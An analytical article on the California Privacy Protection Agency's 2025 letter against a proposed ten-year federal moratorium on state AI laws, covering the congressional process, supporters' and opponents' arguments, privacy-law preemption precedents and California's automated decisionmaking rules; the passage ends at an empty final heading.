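# The California Privacy Protection Agency's 2025 letter against the federal moratorium on state AI laws

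## The proposed ten-year moratorium and the case for it

On 12 May 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) wrote to Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the US House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat. In the letter, *Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025), the agency's executive director, Tom Kemp, asked them to drop a budget bill provision that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws on artificial intelligence (AI) and automated decisions.

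California's voters created the agency in 2020 by passing Proposition 24, which drew nearly nine and a half million votes. A five-member board of experts in privacy, technology and consumer rights governs it. The agency enforces the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA), which lets Californians see and delete the personal information that businesses hold about them and forbid its sale. Proposition 24 strengthened the CCPA and required the agency to write rules on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), California's term for technology that processes personal information to make decisions about people in place of human judgment. According to the CPPA's (2025) announcement of the letter, those rules were to govern consumers' rights to learn how businesses use ADMT and to opt out. The rules were still in draft in May 2025, and Kemp counted them among the protections that the federal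 provision threatened. By November 2025 the agency was calling itself CalPrivacy.

Under the US Constitution, federal law is supreme, so it preempts, or displaces, state law when the two conflict or when Congress has decided to occupy a field alone. Congress can also specify in a statute which state laws must yield, which lawyers call express preemption. In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer (2025) classed the ten-year moratorium as express preemption. Frazier is a law fellow at the University of Texas and Thierer works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank; both argued for the moratorium. In *Policy analysis*, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, who runs the Washington office of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, was less sure that the term fits, because he thought preemption requires Congress to adopt some policy of its own in the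 area it takes from the states. A moratorium without such a policy seemed to him like a fallback, though possibly an easier one to defend in court.

### Why the sponsors chose a budget bill

Most bills need 60 votes in the 100-seat Senate to get past a filibuster, the practice of blocking a vote by prolonging debate. The reconciliation procedure lets the Senate pass budget legislation by a simple majority. Republicans held 53 seats in 2025, so a separate moratorium bill would have needed at least seven Democratic votes, as Inside Global Tech (2025), a law firm's blog, pointed out. Republicans could have passed the moratorium without Democratic votes as part of a reconciliation bill. Axios (2025) described the committee's technology provisions as priorities that are "normally a heavy lift to pass on their own".

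The bill was meant to reduce the deficit. In a memo of 11 May, *Full Committee Markup on May 13, 2025*, the committee's Republican staff wrote that the House had instructed the committee to propose changes in law that would cut the deficit by at least $880 billion over ten years. A ban on enforcing state law does not directly save the federal government money, and the Senate's Byrd rule keeps provisions extraneous to the budget out of reconciliation bills. The drafters therefore put the moratorium in the same section as a $500 million appropriation for the Department of Commerce to modernise federal computer systems with commercial AI.

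Guthrie defended the pairing as a way "to protect the integrity of this project" from state AI laws, Jedidiah Bracy reported in *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said the moratorium would "safeguard" the money. Guthrie had credited him with an instrumental part in drafting the moratorium, according to Privacy Daily's *House Republican AI Moratorium Doesn't Block Consumer Protection Claims* (2025). Zweifel-Keegan explained the reasoning that the government cannot modernise its systems efficiently if conflicting state laws slow the spread of commercial AI. He expected critics to find this contrived, and it is a stretch, because the appropriation was for one department's modernisation programme while the ban reached AI laws in every state and on almost any subject. In the version the House passed, the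 money would have lapsed in September 2034, before the ten years were up.

### From committee text to House passage

The House Energy and Commerce Committee published the text of the moratorium on Sunday 11 May, the day before Kemp's letter. Section 43201(c) of the *Committee Print* (2025) provides that no state "or political subdivision thereof may enforce any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years after the bill's enactment. Political subdivisions are local governments such as cities and counties. The bill defines an automated decision system as a computational process whose score, classification or recommendation materially influences or replaces a human decision. It makes exceptions, chiefly for general laws that treat AI and comparable technology alike.

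The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws, including those already in force, but not from passing new ones. In California alone, it would have blocked enforcement of more than 20 laws from the previous year, according to The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025).

The House Energy and Commerce Committee took up the bill on the afternoon of 13 May and sat through the night. Pallone's amendment to strike the moratorium failed by 24 votes to 29. Early on 14 May the committee approved the communications part of the bill, which contained the moratorium, by 29 to 24. The committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2025) records both votes. The news site The Markup and others reported the approval vote as 30 to 24, which was the tally for the health part of the bill.

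Two days later the House Budget Committee, which was combining the various committees' legislation, voted the package down. It reversed itself at a late session on Sunday 18 May, which Hill Heat recorded in *Markup of 2025 Budget Reconciliation Omnibus, Reconvened* (2025). Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried again to remove the moratorium in the Rules Committee and failed. On 22 May the House passed the bill, H.R. 1, by 215 votes to 214. As the IAPP observed at the time, the bill's taxes and spending drew far more attention than the moratorium, so the margin should not be read as a verdict on AI policy.

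The committee text covered laws "regulating" AI. The House of Representatives' bill, now titled the *One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, covered laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI systems and models "entered into interstate commerce". It also exempted any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty. A committee spokesperson told the IAPP that the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and were important for enforcing laws against child sexual abuse material. The criminal exception was a real concession. The words about interstate commerce probably did little to narrow the ban, since Obernolte argued for it on the grounds that most deployment of AI is "obviously interstate commerce".

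### The supporters' argument

Thierer proposed a "learning period" for AI in May 2024, a pause on burdensome new rules while policymakers studied the technology. *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (Justin Hendrix, 2025) traced the moratorium to that proposal. At a hearing on 8 May 2025, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, asked technology executives whether they would support a ten-year "learning period" for the states. The House text appeared three days later.

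Section 43201(c) was harsher than the pause Thierer had described. His pause applied to new rules, both federal and state, and R Street had told the House committee that existing laws would stay enforceable. The section did not limit federal regulators, and it suspended state AI laws already on the books, yet on 13 May Thierer was still defending "an AI moratorium on NEW state regulatory enactments".

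His case for acting rested on the volume of state legislation. Frazier and Thierer wrote in *1,000 AI Bills* (2025) that American lawmakers had introduced 1,000 AI bills in just over four months of 2025, the vast majority of them in the states. They were more worried about the bills' combined effect than about any single bill. Their example was the RAISE Act, then before New York's legislature, which would have required the largest AI developers to undergo a yearly inspection by an outside auditor. If even a handful of states passed their own versions, a developer would have to find different auditors in different states, each applying a different standard. Bills against algorithmic discrimination also relied on open-ended terms, such as "reasonable care" and "high-risk", which trial courts would have to interpret. And a single large state could in effect legislate for the country. Many of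 the companies that build the most powerful models are Californian, and in 2024 California's legislature passed a safety bill for those models, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

The figure of 1,000 makes the burden look heavier than it was, because it counts proposals, including federal bills and state bills that Frazier and Thierer liked, such as a Montana law protecting the public's access to computing power. The Markup cited a narrower count of nearly 600 state bills to regulate AI in 2025. It reported that states had passed a little over 130 in 2024, which is still a lot of law for a small company to follow.

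Supporters argued that the harm from state AI laws would fall mainly on small companies. In the committee debate, Obernolte said that without a moratorium, "the people we are hurting the worst are the entrepreneurs" (S&P Global, 2025). On this view, a patchwork of state laws protects incumbents, because a large company can afford a compliance department for fifty states and a startup cannot. Frazier and Thierer argued that the patchwork also harms developers of open-source AI, who typically lack the resources to handle such complexity.

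Large companies also wanted relief. Meta told the White House in April that state rules would raise compliance costs, according to Accounting Today's *AI regulation ban tucked into GOP tax bill*. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said at Cruz's hearing that he found it "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 sets of rules. He asked for a single, light federal framework, but when Cruz asked about a ten-year learning period, he said he was not sure what that meant. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce came closer to endorsing a pause, and told a House hearing that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI by themselves.

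Supporters of the moratorium also cited competition with China. Guthrie argued that the United States had to "make sure that we win the battle against China", and that regulating as Europe or California does would make it uncompetitive. Obernolte called a patchwork of state rules "the fastest way to secure Chinese dominance of AI". This argument probably had the most political force in Washington, and it is the hardest to check. Frazier and Thierer, who also made it, did not estimate how much state laws would slow American developers.

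Obernolte also argued that Congress should write the rules for AI and that state laws would make this harder. "No one believes that AI should be unregulated," he told the committee, and "No one wants this to go on for ten years." He said that states with their own privacy regimes felt a "creative ownership" of them and had therefore resisted a federal privacy law in 2024, and that a moratorium would keep the same thing from happening with AI. According to *Markup of Budget Reconciliation Text* (2025), an unsigned summary of the debate, he also said that the ban would apply only until Congress passed a preemptive law. The moratorium's text had no such condition. A later Congress could have replaced the moratorium at any time, but otherwise it would have run for the full ten years.

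Lori Trahan (2025), a Massachusetts Democrat, drew the opposite lesson from the privacy bill. She blamed its failure on Republican leaders who gave in to lobbying by large technology companies, and she expected a moratorium to remove the remaining pressure on Congress. Yet she granted that a patchwork of state laws "is not good for innovation, for business, or consumers", and a year later she and Obernolte both put their names to a draft federal bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, was also open to federal preemption but thought ten years was too long. The premise therefore had some support in both parties, and much of the disagreement was about suspending state law before Congress had agreed on a replacement.

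Supporters answered that states would still have legal tools during the moratorium. Frazier and Thierer listed the general laws that would continue to apply to AI, including civil rights law, product liability and the prohibitions on unfair and deceptive practices. They also quoted Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, as saying that existing law contains no exemption for AI.

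Supporters could also point to Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado. In May 2024 he signed the first broad state law on high-risk AI systems, but warned that a patchwork of such laws would deter competition and urged Congress to set a national standard. A year later his spokesman said Polis was "generally supportive" of a federal moratorium, to give Congress time to find "a true 50-state solution", though he would have preferred it to last two to four years instead of ten.

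### The precedents

Frazier and Thierer argued that Congress had cleared away state rules before without writing a full replacement. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 barred states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 forbade states to "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" any company from offering telecommunications services. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred states from taxing internet access and from placing "multiple and discriminatory taxes" on electronic commerce. National markets developed in all of these industries, and Cruz credited the internet tax moratorium with helping to bring about the investment and productivity boom of the late 1990s.

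These examples are good evidence that Congress may restrain the states for the sake of a national market, but they are weaker models for Section 43201(c). Telecommunications companies still answered to the Federal Communications Commission after 1996, and airlines to the Federal Aviation Administration on safety, whereas AI had no dedicated federal regulator. The internet statute stopped only one kind of state action, taxation, which Zweifel-Keegan considered much more closely linked to interstate commerce than AI development is. Cruz called the statute a ten-year moratorium, but Congress first enacted it for three years and later made it permanent. The permanent extension fits poorly with Obernolte's assurance that nobody wanted the AI ban to last even ten years.

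Omer Tene, a partner at the law firm Goodwin, shared the industry's alarm at an "avalanche" of state bills, but he told Bracy that federal moratoriums are rare and have usually covered narrow, federally regulated technologies such as commercial drones. This one, he said, covered an all-encompassing technology "absent any semblance of federal regulation". The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank that examined how Congress had handled earlier technologies, concluded that September that universal preemption was "likely unnecessary for now", because only Colorado had passed a sweeping law with extensive duties for developers, its leaders were already thinking of revising it, and no single state was close to setting policy for the whole country. Carnegie did find a good case for federal rules on the development of AI models, because the industry is national and the federal government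 has been building expertise in it.

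## What the agency and other state officials told Congress

Kemp's three-page letter for the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) is mostly about privacy law, with little about AI itself. He argued that the states have written much of America's privacy law, that Congress has usually let them, and that the moratorium would break with this practice.

### Existing rights and the will of the voters

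Kemp first argued that the moratorium "could rob millions of Americans of rights they already enjoy". He mainly meant the rights that state laws give people over profiling, in which a company uses software to evaluate people or predict their behaviour from their personal data.

This was truer of other states than of California. Colorado and Virginia were the first to let people opt out of profiling, and most states that passed privacy laws later copied them, as the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) and New Jersey's attorney general, Matthew Platkin, had told the same committee in a letter of 7 April. Residents of those states could lose a right they already had, while Californians were still waiting for the ADMT rules and stood to lose mostly promised protections. Kemp also assumed, without arguing the point, that the moratorium's wording covered privacy laws.

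He added that the moratorium would overrule the will of the voters who passed Proposition 24. This was a political argument rather than a legal one, because Congress can displace a ballot measure as readily as any other state law. Proposition 24 bars California's legislature from weakening the CCPA, but it cannot bind Congress. The agency had also made this argument in 2024, when Congress was considering a national privacy law. The agency's chair, Jennifer Urban, said then that Californians had voted for a floor under their protections, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Privacy Agency Talks Specter of Federal Preemption*.

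Kemp gave only part of a sentence to the objection that the provision had nothing to do with the budget, though that objection later mattered a good deal in the Senate.

### Twenty state laws and a large economy

Kemp answered the complaint about differing state rules by pointing to California's record. The state had just become the world's fourth largest economy, and he cited a count by the governor's office that put 32 of the top 50 AI companies there. Twenty other states had passed comprehensive privacy laws, which cover nearly all kinds of personal data, and businesses had kept operating. He concluded that state protections "do not impede business operations or technological advancement".

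The evidence does not support so strong a claim. California was rich before it had the CCPA, and the size of its economy does not show how large it would have been without the law. The record does show that a fairly strict privacy law did not drive the AI industry out of the state. The two sides disagreed about how much companies spend on complying with state laws, but Kemp gave no estimate, and neither had Frazier and Thierer. It seems clear that complying costs something, since Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Opposes ‘Weaker’ Federal Privacy Bill* (2026) described companies as having to adapt to nearly two dozen state privacy laws.

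The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) gave better evidence in a June 2024 letter, which pointed out that Microsoft had promised to extend the CCPA's rights to customers throughout the United States. A company can often satisfy many laws at once by following the strictest. Microsoft can afford to do this, but Obernolte was worried about startups. Many state privacy laws do spare small firms, because they apply only above certain thresholds of revenue or data processing. The Microsoft example is also awkward for the agency, because if companies everywhere follow California's rules as the strictest, California is in effect legislating for the country, which is what Frazier and Thierer objected to.

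Kemp's statement that all twenty laws "provide similar protections" needs more qualification, and even the number is doubtful. His list includes Florida and Nevada, which the agency had left out of its April list and omitted again in June. EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund (2025), two consumer advocacy groups, also left out both states when they graded the country's comprehensive privacy laws that January, and counted 19, including California's.

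Their grades ranged from 69, a B+, for California's law to 4 for Iowa's. Maryland's came second with 52, and nine of the 19 laws failed. The two groups want strict limits on how much data companies may collect and a right for consumers to sue, so they marked down laws that lack these. *Preemption and Privacy Law* (2025), written by a legislative attorney at the more neutral Congressional Research Service, came closer to Kemp's view. It found that the state laws generally give consumers similar rights, such as getting a copy of their data, having it deleted and stopping its sale. The two findings are compatible because the laws grant similar rights but differ in how much they restrict companies when consumers don't use those rights.

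The agency and Platkin credited the similarity of the state privacy laws to "intentional collaboration among the states". EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund instead attributed it to lobbying, and reported that the vast majority of the laws closely follow a model that Amazon and other large companies first drafted. If that is right, the technology industry had less reason to complain about a patchwork of privacy laws, because it supplied much of the model itself, and the states deserve less credit for the consistency.

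These were privacy laws, while the bills that alarmed Frazier and Thierer dealt with algorithmic discrimination and audits of AI developers. Similar state rules on deleting personal data are weak evidence that states would agree on those other issues.

### Are federal privacy laws floors?

Kemp's main legal argument was that Congress normally treats federal privacy law as a floor, setting minimum protections and letting states go further. He cited the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which protects medical information held by doctors and insurers, and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which governs what financial institutions do with their customers' data. California has built on each with a stricter law, the Confidentiality of Medical Information Act and the Financial Information Privacy Act, respectively.

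This is right as a description of the usual practice. The Congressional Research Service found that federal privacy laws generally leave room for states to add their own standards. IAPP's *US federal privacy preemption part 1* names eight other federal statutes that leave stricter state law in place, on subjects from video rental records to telemarketing. It also notes that preemption has become more common over time.

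The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, which regulates commercial email, is a clear exception. Under the U.S. Code, it supersedes any state law that "expressly regulates the use of electronic mail to send commercial messages", unless the law prohibits falsity or deception. It displaced a broad ban on spam that California had recently passed and that was due to take effect the same day as CAN-SPAM, 1 January 2004, as FindLaw's *Congressional Cure-All For Consumers’ Clogged Inboxes* explained at the time. Like the moratorium, CAN-SPAM spares general state laws, in its case those not specific to email, such as trespass and contract law.

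The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which governs the reports that credit bureaus compile on consumers, is a mixed case. At first it displaced only state laws that were inconsistent with it. In 1996 Congress added a list of subjects on which states could impose no requirements. That list was due to expire in 2004, but in 2003 Congress made it permanent, much as it did with the ban on internet taxes.

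Officials and judges disagree about how much this list covers. The Congressional Research Service reports that courts have read it more narrowly than they usually read preemption clauses of this type. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Fair Credit Reporting Act; Preemption of State Laws* (2025), an interpretive rule issued that October, reads the list as preempting most state regulation of credit reporting. In 2022 the bureau had described the list's preemptive effect as narrow. It withdrew that interpretation on 12 May 2025, the day Kemp sent his letter.

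The agency had been relying on the narrow reading. In April it cited the Fair Credit Reporting Act as another federal law that lets states go further, and supported this with the interpretive rules. In May Kemp left the act out of his examples. He gave no reason, and he may just have wanted a shorter list.

Kemp kept California's Financial Information Privacy Act as an example of a state law that builds on a federal minimum, but the courts had already found that another federal law preempted part of it. The California act required banks to give customers yearly notice, and a chance to refuse, before sharing their information with affiliated companies. The banks sued, and in 2005 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that the Fair Credit Reporting Act preempted this requirement for the kind of information that goes into credit reports. A lower court then threw out all the restrictions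 on sharing with affiliates, but in 2008 the Ninth Circuit voted two to one to restore those that were not preempted. Proskauer's *California's Financial Information Privacy Act Affiliate Sharing Provisions Narrowly Survive Complete Preemption* (2008) describes the litigation.

Kemp correctly wrote that "many" federal privacy laws preserve stricter state law, but his closing appeal to Congress's "longstanding approach" made the practice sound more uniform than it is. Future of Privacy Forum's *Preemption in US Federal Privacy Laws*, a survey of twelve statutes, describes the choice between floor and ceiling as too simple, because Congress often displaces state law on some points and leaves it alone on others.

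This does little to support the moratorium, though, because CAN-SPAM and the Fair Credit Reporting Act both set federal rules on the subjects where they preempted state law.

### An argument the agency had made before

Since 2022, the agency had been asking Congress to make any federal privacy law a minimum standard that states could exceed. That July, its board voted unanimously to oppose the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a national privacy bill, and any other bill that would preempt the CCPA. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2022) announced that the board would support a "true floor". Early in 2023, before a House hearing on a national privacy standard, the agency joined Governor Newsom and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in a letter opposing the same bill's preemption clause. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Attorney General Bonta, Governor Newsom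 and CPPA File Letter* summarized their request as a "floor, not a ceiling". The June 2024 letter opposed a successor bill, the American Privacy Rights Act, on the same ground, and in April 2026 the California Privacy Protection Agency (2026) made the same argument against the SECURE Data Act.

The agency also reused some of its wording. In 2024, April 2025 and May 2025, it observed that California's stricter medical and financial privacy laws had not stopped the state from becoming one of the world's largest economies. Having these arguments ready must have helped Kemp answer the committee within a day.

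The agency's arguments against the 2022 and 2024 privacy bills only partly fit the moratorium. Those bills would have overridden state laws but given Americans federal privacy rights in exchange, and the agency objected that the federal rights were weaker. It made sense then to ask that federal law set a minimum that states could exceed. In May 2025 there was no federal AI law to set either a minimum or a maximum. Kemp mentioned "gaps in consumer safeguards" but did not develop the point, which was probably the strongest available to him.

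### What the June joint letter added

On 23 June the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) and the Democratic attorneys general of California, Connecticut, Delaware, New Jersey, Oregon and Vermont wrote to the Senate's leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer. They warned that the moratorium would create a "regulatory vacuum" that would benefit AI developers, and called it "highly unusual" for Congress to preempt the states where it has no law of its own. That description is fair, even though Congress did something similar in the Internet Tax Freedom Act.

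By then the Senate was working on a version that used federal money as leverage. The seven officials objected to any proposal that would unduly constrain the states, whether it preempted their laws outright or made federal funds conditional on compliance. A state that cannot do without the money has little more freedom under a funding condition than under outright preemption.

They also called the complaint about a patchwork "overstated". They repeated that state privacy laws are consistent, and mentioned that privacy regulators from seven states had formed a bipartisan consortium that April to discuss new laws and shared priorities. Such a consortium can help regulators coordinate enforcement, but legislatures remain free to pass different laws.

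In the same letter they called for "diverse regulatory approaches" to AI, which is hard to reconcile with praise for consistency unless states experiment first and converge later. Kemp had relied on this idea in May, when he called the states "laboratories of our democracy", and the joint letter gave examples. California passed the first law requiring companies to report data breaches in 2002, and all 50 states now have one. Vermont was the first to make data brokers register, in 2018, and California, Oregon and Texas followed. Colorado extended its privacy law to neural data (information about activity in a person's nervous system), and other states copied it. These are good examples of convergence. They show that legislators liked what other states had done, but not necessarily that the laws worked. Until the copying is finished, companies also still face different rules in different places.

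The officials also argued that state authorities are often the first to receive complaints and spot bad practices. The April letter had offered some support for this. It described more than half a dozen enforcement actions against data brokers in California, including one against National Public Data, whose breach had exposed 2.9 billion records. It also cited a suit by Texas's Republican attorney general against the insurer Allstate over the tracking of drivers' phones. These cases show that both Democratic and Republican states enforce their privacy laws, though none concerned AI.

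The May letter had described no concrete harm to anyone. The joint letter said that automated tools might disclose an employee's pregnancy or help an employer monitor union activity. For the union example, it cited a 2020 press report that the grocery chain Whole Foods used a heat map to track which stores might unionise. The CPPA had already used the pregnancy example when it announced the May letter, where it also mentioned sexual orientation. The joint letter did not name a state law that had prevented either harm, and doing so would have made the passage stronger.

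### The other state officials

State opposition extended well beyond the agency and its Democratic allies, and most of it had little to do with data privacy. The National Conference of State Legislatures wrote to the House committee around the time of its vote. It cited the about 550 AI bills introduced that year in at least 45 states and Puerto Rico as proof of state leadership (NCSL, 2025), though Frazier and Thierer had used much the same fact as proof of the problem.

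On 16 May, 40 attorneys general of both parties, representing 37 states, the District of Columbia and two territories, also sent Congress a letter. They cited harms from AI beyond the loss of privacy and offered to work with Congress on a federal framework. Their letter carried some authority because attorneys general enforce many of the laws in question. When the idea of a moratorium came up again that November, 36 of them wrote again, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025).

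State legislators followed with a letter on 3 June. MacKenzie reported in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption* that 260 legislators from all 50 states signed it, including 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent. Because they were a small fraction of the more than 7,000 state legislators, and advocacy groups organised the effort, the even party split is better evidence of opinion in the legislatures than the number of signers. The lead signers were Brandon Guffey, a Republican from South Carolina, and Liz Larson, a Democrat from South Dakota.

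The state lawmakers wrote about scams aimed at the elderly, online threats to young people, and the position of workers and artists. StateScoop also listed algorithmic discrimination and job losses among their concerns. Despite the promise that Congress would soon legislate, the lawmakers saw little reason to suspend their own laws while they waited. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* quotes them as citing "the long absence of federal action to address privacy and social media harms". Kemp had not used this argument in May.

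Another letter went to the leaders of both chambers on 26 June on behalf of states, cities, counties and municipalities. NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers, published it.

The next day, Thune and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, received the letter that was hardest for the sponsors to dismiss. Seventeen Republican Governors (2025), including Sarah Sanders of Arkansas, Brian Kemp of Georgia and Spencer Cox of Utah, called the budget bill "a win for the American people" but said this one provision should be removed. They defended laws that Republican states had passed. Arkansas had banned sexually explicit AI images of real people and protected residents against the unauthorised use of their likeness, and Utah required businesses to disclose when a customer was dealing with an AI. The governors overstated the provision's reach when they wrote that it would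 stop states from regulating AI "in any way", because it had exceptions.

They also discussed China, which neither of the agency's letters mentioned. They agreed that the United States was in a contest for AI dominance and supported President Trump's aim of winning it, but said the country should not sacrifice its people's health and safety to do so. As allies of the president, they could answer Guthrie and Obernolte from shared premises, which a California privacy regulator could hardly have done.

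The moratorium's opponents wanted different things from Congress. The agency's board had resolved in 2022 to oppose any bill that preempted the CCPA, even if the accompanying federal law was good. The attorneys general and the legislators were more willing to discuss a federal role. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the groups behind the legislators' letter, saw "room for a debate" on preempting a limited set of state AI laws if Congress passed a framework at the same time. Officials could also oppose the moratorium without admiring California's privacy law. The governors of Iowa, Tennessee and Utah, the three states with the lowest scores in the ranking by EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund, all signed the Republican letter.

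## Whether the moratorium would have blocked California's rules on automated decisions

Kemp told Congress that the moratorium would take away rights people already had. Frazier and Thierer, who supported the moratorium, wrote that the CCPA would generally stay enforceable because it applies to businesses according to their revenue and the amount of data they process, whatever technology they use. They thought only provisions that single out AI were at risk. Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, thought it reasonable to read one of the bill's exceptions as sparing privacy law. But she told The Markup that states "can't count on the fact that courts will see it this way".

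These positions are closer than they look. The ADMT rules are the part of California's privacy law aimed most directly at automated decisions, so the moratorium could have blocked them even if Frazier and Thierer were right about the rest of the CCPA. The version that the House passed very probably would have blocked them.

### What the ADMT rules require

Section 1798.185(a)(15) of California's Civil Code, quoted in a comment letter by the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025), directs the agency to write the rules. It covers profiling and requires businesses to include "meaningful information about the logic involved" when they answer an access request. The provision left the agency to decide which technology and which decisions to cover, and most of the later dispute was about those choices.

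Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), technology does not count as automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) if a human reviewer knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A manager who approves every score without looking at it does not meet that test.

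The rules apply only when a business uses automated decisionmaking technology for a "significant decision". These are decisions that give or deny someone financial or lending services, housing, education, work or pay, or healthcare. Advertising does not count.

Before such a business uses the technology on someone, it must explain the specific purpose, how the technology uses personal information to reach a decision, and how the business would decide if the person opted out. It must let people opt out, and if someone does so after processing has begun, it must stop within 15 business days. On request, it must also tell a person how the technology arrived at its output about them and what part that output played in the decision. It may withhold trade secrets.

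The opt-out is limited, because a business need not offer it if people can appeal to a human reviewer with the power to overturn the decision. Employers and colleges also need not offer it when they use a tool only to assess whether an applicant can do the job or the course, if the tool works and does not unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers software that assigns work or sets pay. The duties of notice and access still apply in all these cases.

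### How the agency narrowed its draft

Earlier drafts went much further. The March 2024 version, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2024), counted software as ADMT even when a human made the decision, if the software's output was a key factor. It covered decisions about insurance, bail and essential goods such as groceries. It also required risk assessments from companies that profiled people for behavioural advertising or used their data to train certain kinds of AI.

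Business groups fought the draft, partly through the legislature. Eighteen state legislators told the agency in a letter of 19 February, *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (2025), that it had no authority to regulate AI under Proposition 24 or any other law. They cited estimates that the full package, which also included cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, would cost $3.5 billion in its first year and initially eliminate 98,000 jobs. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency's AI Rule* (2025) cited the letter's lead signer, Jacqui Irwin, as saying that the California Chamber of Commerce had drafted it.

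The agency's board began to back away from the rules on 4 April. Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Agency Cuts Back AI Rules Amid Tech Pressure* (2025) reported that one member, Alastair Mactaggart, who had led the campaign for Proposition 24, warned that "we will be sued repeatedly and by many parties" if the board passed them. Later that month, Governor Newsom wrote to the board, urging it to narrow the rules. KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side* called the letter unusual. Nearly 30 unions and advocacy groups had asked the agency to hold firm.

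In early May the board voted unanimously for a much narrower draft. It no longer covered behavioural advertising, dropped the phrase "artificial intelligence" and limited ADMT to technology that replaces human judgment. According to CalMatters' *California regulator weakens AI rules* (2025), agency staff estimated that the changes would cut businesses' first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million and exempt 90 per cent of the businesses originally covered. Critics told CalMatters that employers could now avoid the rules by claiming that their software only advised a human. The agency later defended the definition as aimed at a higher-risk use of the technology, in which no human is involved.

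The California Privacy Protection Agency published this draft for comment on 9 May, three days before Kemp wrote to Congress, and says it made no further substantive changes after comments closed on 2 June. The board adopted the rules unanimously on 24 July, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Adopts Automated Tech, Cyber Rules* (2025). The California Office of Administrative Law, which reviews new state regulations, approved them on 22 September in its *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025), and they took effect on 1 January 2026.

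Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the requirements for automated decision-making technology (ADMT), according to the agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). National Law Review's *California's ADMT Regulations* (2026) gave the same date in February 2026.

In May 2025, California law required the agency to create these rights, but Californians could not yet use them. Residents of Colorado, Virginia and several other states could already opt out of some kinds of profiling.

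### What the bill counted as an automated decision system

Under the bill that the U.S. House of Representatives passed, software that influenced or replaced a human decision was an automated decision system only if it was derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI.

The bill's definition overlaps heavily with California's definition of ADMT, and most software that scores people would meet both, but each covers some software that the other does not. The federal definition includes software that merely influences a human, much as the agency's draft of March 2024 did. California's final definition leaves such software out, but it includes any computation that replaces human judgment, however simple. For example, a program that rejects every job applicant without a driving licence, because a manager wrote that rule into it, could be ADMT. It is hard to call that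 program "derived from" data analytics, so California might have been able to keep enforcing the ADMT rules against programs like it.

Deleting the words "artificial intelligence" from the California draft would not by itself have exempted the rules from the moratorium, because the federal bill listed automated decision systems separately from AI systems. Critics in California had objected that the agency had no power over AI, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) told the agency in June that the new draft would very likely still regulate AI systems through its definition of automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT).

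### Whether the exceptions were separate

The bill allowed states to keep enforcing a law that:

1. has the primary purpose and effect of removing legal obstacles to AI or automated decision systems, or of streamlining procedures such as licensing and zoning so as to help people adopt them;
2. imposes no substantive requirement on such systems, for example on their design, data handling or documentation, unless the requirement comes from federal law, or comes from a generally applicable law that treats other systems with comparable functions in the same manner; and
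3. imposes no fee or bond on them, unless it is reasonable, based on cost and the same for comparable systems.

After these three conditions came an "or" and the exemption for provisions that carry a criminal penalty.

The three conditions all describe "any law or regulation that" does certain things, and the word "and" comes before the last one, so on an ordinary reading one law must meet all three. A law would then have to treat AI like everything else and also have the main purpose of easing the use of AI, but a state's civil rights or consumer protection law has no such purpose.

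Frazier and Thierer instead listed the conditions as separate exceptions, any one of which would save a state law. They called the exception about comparable systems "crucial" and relied on it when they assured readers that general laws would survive. Their reading has some merit. Few generally applicable laws are mainly meant to promote AI, so if a law had to meet every condition, the words about generally applicable laws would have almost no effect, a result courts usually try to avoid.

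But the drafters wrote "or" between the two purposes in the first condition and again before the criminal exemption, so the "and" looks deliberate. Treating the conditions as fully separate exceptions would also be absurd, because the moratorium would then have blocked almost nothing. Any state law that charged no fee would have been exempt under the third condition alone, even a complete ban on using AI in hiring.

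A court could have avoided both problems by treating the first condition as one exception and the other two together as another. The sponsors may well have meant this, and it fits what they told the public. But the House passed different wording, and a company fighting a state law would have had every reason to insist on it, so Kak was right to be cautious about the courts.

### An employer that scores job applicants

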